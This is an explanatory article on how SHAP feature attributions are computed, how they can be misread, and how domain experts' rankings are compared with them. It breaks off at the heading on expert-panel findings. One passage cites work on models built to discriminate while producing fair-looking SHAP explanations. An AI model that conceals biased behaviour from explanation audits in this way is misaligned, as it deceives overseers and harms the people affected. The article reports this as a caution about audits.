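# How domain experts evaluate feature-attribution explanations such as SHAP

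## What a SHAP value is and what experts are asked to judge

A doctor in an intensive-care unit sees that a machine-learning model estimates a patient's risk of death at 60%. A bar chart beside the estimate shows the contributing factors. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, accounts for 22.5 points, and age for 17.5. The chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each of the model's inputs (its "features") a score for its contribution to the output. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that lenders and public agencies also use such explanations to justify decisions to the people they affect, guide the staff who review those decisions, and satisfy regulators.

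Many people who read these charts are domain experts, trained in medicine, credit or fraud detection rather than machine learning. Researchers have asked these experts whether they agree with the scores and whether they like them, and have tested whether the experts read the scores correctly and make better decisions with them. Telling these four questions apart takes some knowledge of what the scores are.

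### The Shapley formula

The best-known scores are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. A feature's SHAP value is its share of that difference. SHAP values are local explanations, meaning that they explain a single prediction. A global explanation summarises the model over many cases, and analysts usually get one by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over those cases.

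For a model with $M$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature $i$ becomes known as well. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if the features become known one at a time in random order. The formula therefore gives the average change in expected output when $i$ becomes known, taken over every possible order.

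Suppose the model in the intensive-care unit has only two inputs. With neither known, the expected output is the average, 20%. With lactate alone known it is 30%, with age alone 25%, and with both 60%. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 10 | 30 |
| Age, then lactate | 35 | 5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

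The two values sum to 40 points, the difference between 20% and 60%. On their own, lactate adds 10 points and age adds 5. The other 25 points appear only when both are known, and the formula splits them equally. So 12.5 of lactate's 22.5 points depend on the patient's age, but the bar chart does not show this dependence.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this additive way of dividing the gap has all of the following three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares plus the average equal the model's output. Missingness means that a missing feature gets nothing. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs, its share does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, so what it means for a feature to be "unknown" has to be decided separately. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics,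 Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this decision is often the most consequential one in the procedure.

### Background data

Most models cannot run on a record with a missing lactate value, so when SHAP treats a feature as unknown, it usually fills in values from background data, a set of reference cases. To find the output with only age known, the software keeps this patient's age, runs the model with each background patient's lactate in turn, and averages the results. The 25% in the example is one of these averages, and the 20% is the average output for the background patients themselves.

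Every SHAP value is therefore a comparison with a set of reference cases, called the background. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates this with a model that adds up its four inputs. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a background of zeros gives SHAP values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 random points between 0 and 10 as the background, the starting value becomes 20.36 and all four SHAP values turn negative, ranging from −0.93 to −3.85. Both sets of values are correct, because each adds up with its starting value to the model's output of 10. The background can also change the explanation for a loan applicant. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes a feature that looks protective against rejection when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, which may contain very different customers. The paper proposes comparing the applicant with cases that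 got the other decision.

Filling blanks at random also creates unrealistic cases when features are correlated. Tang, McGetrick and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory deep-learning-driven early risk stratification of significant neurological injury*, explained a neural network that predicts brain injury in children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The network's inputs include weight and body surface area, so filling each blank independently could pair a newborn's weight with a teenager's body surface area. The alternative is to fill a blank only with values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same result only when the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the second approach, then offered independence as a simplifying assumption, which reduces the second approach to the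 first.

The size of the background also affects SHAP values. The official SHAP documentation suggests using 100 random cases. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this on a small neural network that predicted intensive-care mortality from inputs including age and lactate, using data from 44,918 admissions. They redrew the background 100 times at each size. Increasing it from 100 cases to 1,000 cut the variance of the SHAP values to about a seventh for lactate and about a fourteenth for age. Even with 1,000 cases, the exact order of the features still changed between draws, more in the middle of the ranking than at either end.

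The instability can change which feature ranks first for a single prediction. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on a deep network for tabular data, using a new random sample of 100 background cases each time. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same prediction gave different top features 42.9% of the time. The problem was much rarer on two much smaller datasets, where the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. An expert who objects to the top feature may therefore sometimes be objecting to an effect of which background cases were sampled.

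### Estimating the values for deep networks and for trees

The formula requires the model's output for every subset of features. Two features have four subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Software avoids computing the output for every subset in different ways, depending on the model.

Kernel SHAP works on any model, including deep networks, because it only has to run the model and read the output. It switches groups of features on and off, records the output each time, and fits a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per feature. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make these coefficients equal the Shapley values. A group of $s$ features gets weight $(M-1)/\bigl[\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\bigr]$, where $M$ is the total number of features, so groups with almost none or almost all of the features count most. With many features, the software can only sample the groups,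 so the values become estimates. Kernel SHAP is also slow. One run over 9,000 credit cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the inner structure of a neural network. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the network's activity for the case being explained with its activity for a reference input, then passes the difference back layer by layer until each input has a share of it. DeepSHAP does this against many background cases and averages the results. The averages are approximate because the rules for passing the difference back treat the nonlinear parts of the network as if they were linear. Tang and colleagues used DeepSHAP with 64 background samples because they had coded diagnoses as numbers, with cardiac arrest as 0. An all-zero reference would have treated a child with cardiac arrest as the neutral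 baseline.

SHAP values for tree ensembles, which are models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, can be computed without such approximation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all feature subsets would end up in each leaf. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. This speed is probably one reason why so many studies with experts explain tree ensembles rather than deep networks. The arithmetic is exact, but when features are correlated, the values depend on which of two versions of TreeSHAP is used. One version fills in left-out features from background data, and the other relies on how the training cases divided at each split.

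### LIME and saliency maps

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is older than SHAP and appears beside it in many studies. LIME makes many copies of a case with some features removed, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a simple linear model with only a few features. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it, and a doctor uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the result. For images, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME removes by greying them out. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations have the same additive form as SHAP's. But LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, so its scores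 need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), a pixel's brightness is the rate at which the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes these rates for all pixels. The method drops the sign and, in a colour image, keeps only the largest value across the colour channels. A bright pixel therefore affects the score strongly when changed, but it may count for or against the class, and the brightnesses do not add up to the prediction. Later methods produce similar-looking heatmaps by quite different calculations, so a radiologist who sees a red patch over a lung needs to know which method drew it.

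### Reading the plots

Experts see SHAP values in plots, and the same values can look quite different from one plot to the next. A local bar chart covers a single case and has one bar per feature, whose direction shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output. A global bar chart usually shows the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's contribution, ignoring its sign. In the network of Tang and colleagues, diagnosis has the longest global bar, but cardiac arrest raised the estimated risk (+0.409) and sepsis lowered it (−0.120). The global chart alone shows that diagnosis matters, but not which diagnoses raise the risk.

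A waterfall plot shows one prediction as a series of steps. It starts at the average output, each bar begins where the last one ended, and the final bar ends at the model's output. For the patient above, the plot would rise from 20% to 42.5% with lactate and then to 60% with age. The intermediate 42.5% is not a prediction, since the output with lactate alone known was 30%. A force plot puts the same bars end to end on one line, with red for features that push the output up and blue for those that push it down. Readers also need to check the units, because many models work internally in log odds, a rescaled form of probability, and a bar of 0.4 on that scale is not 40 percentage points.

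Of the common displays, the summary plot shows the most information. Each row is a feature, each dot in the row is one person, and the dot's horizontal position is that person's SHAP value for the feature. Colour shows the feature's own value, from blue for low to red for high. Lundberg and colleagues drew a summary plot for a tree ensemble that predicted deaths over twenty years among 9,932 people in a US health survey. Age was the top row, with colours running smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right. Systolic blood pressure had a long red tail to the right and no tail to the left, meaning that high readings raised the predicted risk a good deal for a minority of people, while low readings didn't lower it much for anyone. A companion display, the dependence plot, plots a feature's SHAP value against the feature's own value. It showed that high blood pressure added more to the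 predicted risk of younger people than of older ones.

### Four questions about the same chart

Suppose that the doctor looks at the bars for lactate and age and agrees with them. In the terms of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), this agreement shows that the explanation is plausible, which means that it matches what a person already believes about the subject. It doesn't show faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can therefore mislead people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying reasons sensible and wrongly assumes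 that those reasons drove the prediction.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier (a support vector machine) that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The words that drove its output included "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message format and had nothing to do with religion. The explanation was useful because its implausibility showed that the model could not be trusted despite its accuracy. So when an expert disagrees with an attribution, the explanation may be unfaithful, the model may be bad, or the expert may be wrong about the world. An agreement score cannot distinguish between these causes.

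Even the original case for SHAP had this problem. Lundberg and Lee supported their method partly by showing that its values matched the credit that online workers assigned in two toy problems, and Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that blur plausibility and faithfulness. The criticism seems a little harsh. The workers' judgement is worth more than usual because the toy models were simple enough for them to understand completely, whereas no doctor can understand a deep network that well.

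Researchers generally measure faithfulness without human judges. They remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes, or they plant a known rule in artificial data and check whether the scores reflect it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review both kinds of test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* and note that they can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

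A third question is whether the reader understands the explanation. A common test is forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. Even a perfectly faithful chart can leave its reader with a misconception, which is a false belief about the model, the explanation or the world. For example, the reader might believe that lowering this patient's lactate would cut the risk by 22.5 points.

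The last question is whether people decide better with the explanation than without it. A hospital presumably cares about this most, and it too is independent of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this independence with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Conversely, a faithful and well-understood chart will not change the doctor's decision if the doctor already knew that lactate and age were the problem.

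### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard classification of ways to test explanations, which sorts studies by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for explanation quality and involves no people. Lundberg and colleagues ran such a test on a tree ensemble that scored the sentiment of airline tweets. For each of 2,928 tweets, they took the word that an attribution method ranked as most negative, replaced that word's value with its value from another tweet, and measured how far the sentiment score rose. SHAP values identified the influential words better than four other methods did. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but somebody still has to show that the proxy tracks anything a user would notice.

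Human-grounded evaluation has people perform a simplified task. Baer and colleagues, for instance, had 200 people do forward simulation on artificial time series, with a simulated classifier in place of a trained model. Lay participants are easier to recruit and cheaper than doctors, and an artificial task lets the experimenter control what participants know beforehand, but the task is far removed from any real decision.

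In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. The usual example is doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), which restates the scheme, adds that the doctors' performance should be compared with a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding one, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. They consider application-grounded evaluation the strongest evidence and also the hardest to get, because experts' time is scarce.

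Application-grounded evaluation requires experts to do their real work using the explanations. A cardiologist who rates SHAP charts from one to five is not doing cardiology, and the exercise is closer to one that Doshi-Velez and Kim list as human-grounded, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. To find out whether the charts help, researchers have to observe the cardiologist making decisions about patients with and without the charts.

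## What can and cannot be inferred from a SHAP value

The intensive-care patient has SHAP values of 22.5 points for lactate and 17.5 for age. Together they account for the whole difference between this patient's estimate and the average estimate for the background patients, with lactate contributing more. Very little else can be inferred from these values without more information about the model.

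Once the age is known, learning the lactate adds 35 points, not 22.5. A doctor always knows the patient's age, so 35 is arguably the more useful number, but the chart doesn't show it.

Neither number is the effect of lowering the lactate. The 35 points are measured from the 25% expected when only the age is known, which is an average over the lactate values of all the background patients. Suppose that half of those patients have a normal lactate and half have a moderately raised one, and that this patient's estimate would be 10% with the normal value and 40% with the moderate one. Lowering the lactate to normal would then cut the estimate from 60% by 50 points, while lowering it to the moderate level would cut it by 20. The only way to find the effect of a particular change is to run the model with the new lactate value.

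The table lists six conclusions that do not follow from a SHAP value alone.

| Invalid reading | Example | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a change, or slope | Lowering lactate would cut the estimate by 22.5 points | The model's output at the new value |
| Stability | Lactate adds about as much for similar patients | SHAP values for those patients |
| Trend | The higher the lactate, the higher the estimate | Evidence that lactate's effect doesn't depend on other inputs |
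| Irrelevance | An input with a score of zero made no difference | Evidence that its contributions didn't cancel out |
| Real-world cause | Treating the lactate would make death less likely | A causal study |
| Fact about the data | Lactate matters more than age for survival in intensive care | A separate statistical analysis |

### Slopes

Sarpong and Commey list unsupported claims that have appeared in published applied papers, among them that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. This is wrong even for the simplest models. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, use the formula for a linear model, in which the SHAP value is

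$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the slope, $x_i$ is the person's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value. Say that each unit of lactate adds 5 points of risk and the average lactate is 2. A patient with a lactate of 6.5 then has a SHAP value of 22.5, a patient with a lactate of 2 has a value of zero, and a patient with a lactate of 1 has a value of −5. The slope is 5 for all three. A negative bar can therefore belong to a feature that raises risk, if this patient happens to have less of it than average.

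When a feature has a curved relationship with the score, the sign of its SHAP value does not show which way to change the feature to raise the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a score with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0, so a person with $x = 1$, who scores 2, has a SHAP value of +2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's score because 2 is the maximum, yet someone with an above-average $x$ and a positive SHAP value might reasonably think that a higher $x$ would raise it.

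### Similar patients and trends

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. The patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor cannot infer from this that age also lowers the estimate for similar patients. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data include people of almost the same age with both positive and negative SHAP values for age.

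A dependence plot would reveal this problem, since it shows many patients at once. The plot is reassuring for the 43-year-old because most patients of about that age have SHAP values between −0.3 and −0.1. The values rise with age and reach zero at 53, but the doctor can't conclude from this that the patient's estimate would be higher at 53, or that the estimate generally rises with age. In another counterexample, the dots in the plot rise with age, but the estimate fell with age when Günther and colleagues varied one patient's age and kept everything else fixed.

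A dependence plot for age may not show the full effect of age on the output, because the output is the sum of all the SHAP values and the plot shows only one of them. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features. In the paper's example, patients who get chest pain during exercise have SHAP values for that symptom ranging from 0.3 to 0.5, so the value depends on something besides the symptom. If the symptom raises the predicted risk more at some ages than at others, part of the effect of age is included in the SHAP values for chest pain.

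Reading a trend from a SHAP dependence plot is valid for additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone, so the plot shows exactly how the output changes with it. Few complex models are additive overall, but some are nearly additive within a small group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that if each of $d$ features leaves a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ unexplained in its own SHAP value, then an additive model can match the original within that group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. This bound weakens quickly as features are added, and with ten features it is already $100\varepsilon$.

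One proposed remedy is an explanation card, which the model's provider would supply with each explanation. The card plots the SHAP values of patients in a region around the patient, defined using the 50 nearest neighbours. It adds a curve estimating each feature's effect on the prediction, and two dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes in output when the feature is varied for any patient in the region. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the curve as an approximate trend. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning that the plot does not show how the prediction changes with a feature such as age. The argument for the card is mathematical and involves only a hypothetical doctor, so it does not show that real doctors would read the dotted lines correctly.

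### Scores of zero

A more serious charge is that SHAP can give no credit to the feature that settles the output. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, construct a model with two yes-or-no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1 and the four rows are equally likely. Feature 1 being 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever feature 2 is, yet the SHAP values suggest that only feature 2 matters. Before either feature is known, the expected output is the average of the four rows, 0.75. Learning feature 1 first raises it by 0.25, to 1. Learning feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and learning feature 1 afterwards lowers it by 0.25, to 1. Feature 1's SHAP value is the average of +0.25 and −0.25, which is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if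 it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. With different outputs in the two rows where feature 1 is 0, feature 2's SHAP value can be arbitrarily large while feature 1's stays at zero.

The feature that decides a model's output can have a SHAP score of zero even when the model's inputs and output vary continuously. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example, so the problem is not limited to models that jump between a few fixed outputs, which may be rare in practice.

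*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives a more lifelike example, a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up and always predicts one for honours students. For an honours student who lives in a city and studies science, SHAP assigns zero to honours status, about 0.08 to living in a city and −0.5 to field of study. If the tree's predictions for non-honours arts students change from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, honours status becomes the top feature for the same science student. This is less surprising if the scores compare the student with others, some of whose predictions have changed, than if they are supposed to be the reasons for one prediction.

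The article also checks every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs for several kinds of mismatch between SHAP values and relevance. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the output. The most common mismatch occurs in more than 99% of the functions, and another occurs in only 1.9%. None of the functions has the complete reversal seen in the student example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a nonzero score. These percentages are for all the non-constant functions of this size, so they don't indicate how often SHAP values would mislead someone using a model trained on hospital data.

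Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the fault to SHAP's value function, $v(S)$, not to Shapley's formula. SHAP uses an expected output for $v(S)$. They replace that expected output with a function that equals 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the two-feature model, feature 1 then gets the full score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0, which matches intuition. However, these scores cannot be negative. A doctor could learn from them that lactate helps to guarantee a high-risk classification, but not whether a given input pushed the risk up or down.

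SHAP ranks features by how much they shift a model's average output, and this ranking often differs from one based on which features guarantee the output. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under each definition, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small iris flower dataset, between 0.05 and 0.17 for boosted tree ensembles on three datasets, and 0.00 for a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong for the iris result. The low scores are not evidence that SHAP computes its values incorrectly, but they do make a SHAP ranking unsuitable for readers who want to know which features guarantee an output.

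### From the model to the world

Readers may also mistake SHAP values for facts about disease, credit or customers, rather than about the model's output. Sarpong and Commey's list of unsupported claims includes the statement that one feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon. For example, lactate is a sign of oxygen shortage, so a model can use it to predict death even if the lactate itself does no harm. A treatment that cleared lactate from the blood but did not correct the oxygen shortage might lower the model's estimate of the risk of death without making the patient safer.

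Ragodos and colleagues looked for this kind of inference in 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, for example that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome or mattered more than another.

One study tested whether SHAP values reflect the true effects of features by simulating 5,000 loan applications with a known linear rule for approval and training a small neural network on them. The network classified 86% of the test cases correctly. For one fictional applicant, a married man with no missed payments, SHAP ranked the absence of missed payments first, although credit score had the largest true effect. It also gave marriage a negative value, although the true effect of marriage was positive. Over 100 applicants, SHAP values matched the true effects no better than random numbers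 did, in either sign or ranking. In 100 more simulated datasets, with independent features and no noise, SHAP values generally had the correct sign less than half the time once there were more than about 20 features.

Much of this result follows from the linear formula above. If a feature is spread evenly around its average, half of the people are below average, and their SHAP values have the opposite sign to the slope. Even exact SHAP values for a perfect model would therefore match the sign of the slope only about half the time. The experiment is good evidence against reading SHAP values as effects, but much weaker evidence about whether they describe the network accurately. Dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the person's feature value and the average recovers the slope in a linear model. In the loan simulation, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects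 from about 0 to about 0.6. The remaining mismatch must have other sources. The married applicant was above average on marriage, so the formula can't explain his negative SHAP value, and the network had probably failed to learn the true rule. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that SHAP can suggest hypotheses about data, which researchers have to test by other means.

### Highlighted pixels

The corresponding mistake with images is to assume that the network has learned to use whatever is in a highlighted region. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) made this idea famous with a heatmap that highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in one class of image than in the other, and the heatmap seemed to show that the classifier was using it as a shortcut.

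Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a heatmap would highlight a watermark only when it was informative. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third, so it was a useful clue only in the first. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

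Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, to the same test images with and without the watermark. With the mark present, pixels in that area received about twice the average importance, whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of the mark explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure. Among networks trained on images with watermarks, whether the mark had been informative explained only 2–3%. The mark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. The heatmaps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

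A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight a metal marker on an X-ray can't conclude that the network learned to use markers as a shortcut. It is less clear whether the heatmaps were unfaithful, because some of the highlighting may reflect a real influence on the output. A network can respond to a mark it has never seen before, and the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test images had them (0.87 instead of 0.90).

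The choice of reference may also matter. Many methods compare each pixel with zero, which makes pixels with large values stand out. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high values, the images looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but the SHAP variant gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. Sarpong and Commey say that a zero reference is almost always wrong for images.

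### What defenders of SHAP reply

Sarpong and Commey argue that failures like these arise when people ask a method a question it was not designed to answer, or leave out a choice that the answer depends on. SHAP values can be correct for a given background and value function. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist for every study to report those choices, along with the model's output scale, the number of samples and the known failures that might apply. They also describe a more general limit, summarising the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no attribution method can combine a few intuitive properties, including a form of faithfulness and scores that add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline.

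Choosing a value function is difficult even when the choice is reported, and Kumar and colleagues call it a catch-22. Filling in unknown features independently creates unrealistic cases, on which the model may behave quite differently. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. A small SHAP value for race therefore doesn't prove that a model makes no use of race.

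Filling in only values that fit the known ones avoids those artificial cases, but then the scores depend on which columns count as features. Suppose the hospital's data contain the same lactate reading twice. Kumar and colleagues' formulas now assign 21.7 points of the patient's 40-point gap to age and 9.2 to each copy of lactate. Lactate previously scored higher than age, but now even its two copies combined score lower, although the duplicate adds no information and every patient's estimate is the same.

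The other common defence is that SHAP works well when features do not interact strongly. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a version of this in *INSTASHAP*. They show that SHAP values can settle every question about a class of models only if none of those models contains interactions, because SHAP splits each interaction equally between the features involved and the split can't be undone from the scores. For example, the intensive-care model would give this patient the same bar chart as a model with no interaction, in which lactate always adds 22.5 points and age always adds 17.5. But with age known, learning the lactate would add 35 points in the intensive-care model and 22.5 in the other.

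Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even when one feature's value is 0.1 and another's is 100.

Enouen and Liu suggest a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If it easily matches the accuracy of the original model, or reproduces its predictions, SHAP values can generally be trusted on that dataset. If it can't, the original model probably relies on interactions that SHAP hides. They ran the check on three neural networks:

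| Task | Measure | Neural network | Additive model | Additive model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes | Error (lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree cover on a plot of land | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

All three fail. For the bikes, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. For the trees, altitude and soil type carry overlapping information because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. The bird classifier fails by far the most, and adding interactions between neighbouring image patches closes less than half of the gap.

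The check is only a rough guide. A failure may mean that the additive model was badly trained, and a pass doesn't prove that the original model is additive, since two models can be equally accurate and work differently. Enouen and Liu also show that when features are correlated, even some additive models contain overlaps that SHAP can't separate. Reproducing the original model's predictions is a stricter test than matching its accuracy. A hospital whose additive model passes either test may not need SHAP, because it could use the additive model instead, and doctors could read lactate's effect on the estimate directly from a curve.

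## Comparing experts' own feature rankings with the model's

Developers of a medical model often want to show that it relies on the same things a doctor would. They commonly ask a few doctors how much each feature should matter, rank the features by their answers, and compare the result with the SHAP ranking. The doctors only have to fill in a form, and the comparison gives a single number that is easy to report. That number measures plausibility, and it depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison.

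### Designing the comparison

A model may have hundreds of inputs, too many for anyone to rate, so researchers have to pick some. In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent neural network (a deep network that reads a sequence of events) on the diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results of 7,537 intensive-care patients to predict who would die. To choose features for rating, they drew four from the network's top 20 for one randomly chosen patient, four from places 20 to 50 and four from the rest. They drew another 18 from a ranking for the whole population. They needed the low-ranked features to find out whether the model gives little weight to something doctors consider vital.

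It also matters whether the experts see the model's ranking first. Rongali and colleagues had five physicians score each feature's clinical relevance from 1 to 5 without knowing how the network had ranked it. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026) instead showed three experts top-ten lists from a graph neural network, a deep network that treats patients as linked points. A feature passed if two of the three accepted it. The paper reports more than 80% agreement, which is less impressive than it sounds because an expert who sees ten sensible-looking risk factors can probably justify most of them, and nobody asked which factors were missing.

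Experts' agreement with the model can be judged against their agreement with each other. In the study by Rongali and colleagues, the correlation between two physicians' scores averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.88 across pairs. One physician gave a 2 to encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function, which the other four scored at 4 or more. The network's scores correlated with the physicians' at 0.58 on average, but at only 0.18 with that physician's. Averaging the five physicians' scores before the comparison raised the correlation to 0.64, because averaging reduces the effect of individual differences in scoring. Researchers should therefore state whether they report the average of the individual correlations or the correlation with the averaged scores.

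### Measuring agreement

Suppose a doctor and SHAP each rank five inputs of the intensive-care model:

| Feature | Doctor's rank | SHAP rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Hour of admission | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

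where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. This looks high, but five features can stand in only 120 orders, and 8 of them would match the doctor's at least this well. A random ranking would reach 0.8 about 7% of the time.

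Other statistics give quite different results for the same table. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) uses feature agreement, the fraction of features that two top-$k$ lists share, and rank agreement, the fraction that also have the same rank in both. The doctor and SHAP have the same top three features, so their feature agreement is 100% for $k = 3$, but it falls to 75% for $k = 4$. Rank agreement over all five features is 20%, because only oxygen saturation has the same rank in both columns. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) leaves out rank agreement in favor of Spearman's correlation, which covers the whole feature set.

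A correlation between two feature lists can miss disagreements if it includes only the features that appear on both. *From Predictive Importance to Causality* (2024) computes its correlation this way when comparing SHAP rankings with lists of causally significant features. If researchers did the same with experts' lists, the calculation would exclude any feature that the experts named and the model ignored.

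The similarity can also depend on how evenly the experts and the model spread importance across features. In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024), physicians and clinical guidelines gave some weight to most features. A boosted tree ensemble did the same, while a single decision tree concentrated on a few features and ignored others, such as histological type. This is partly why the ensemble usually matched the physicians and guidelines better than the single tree did.

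### What the panels found

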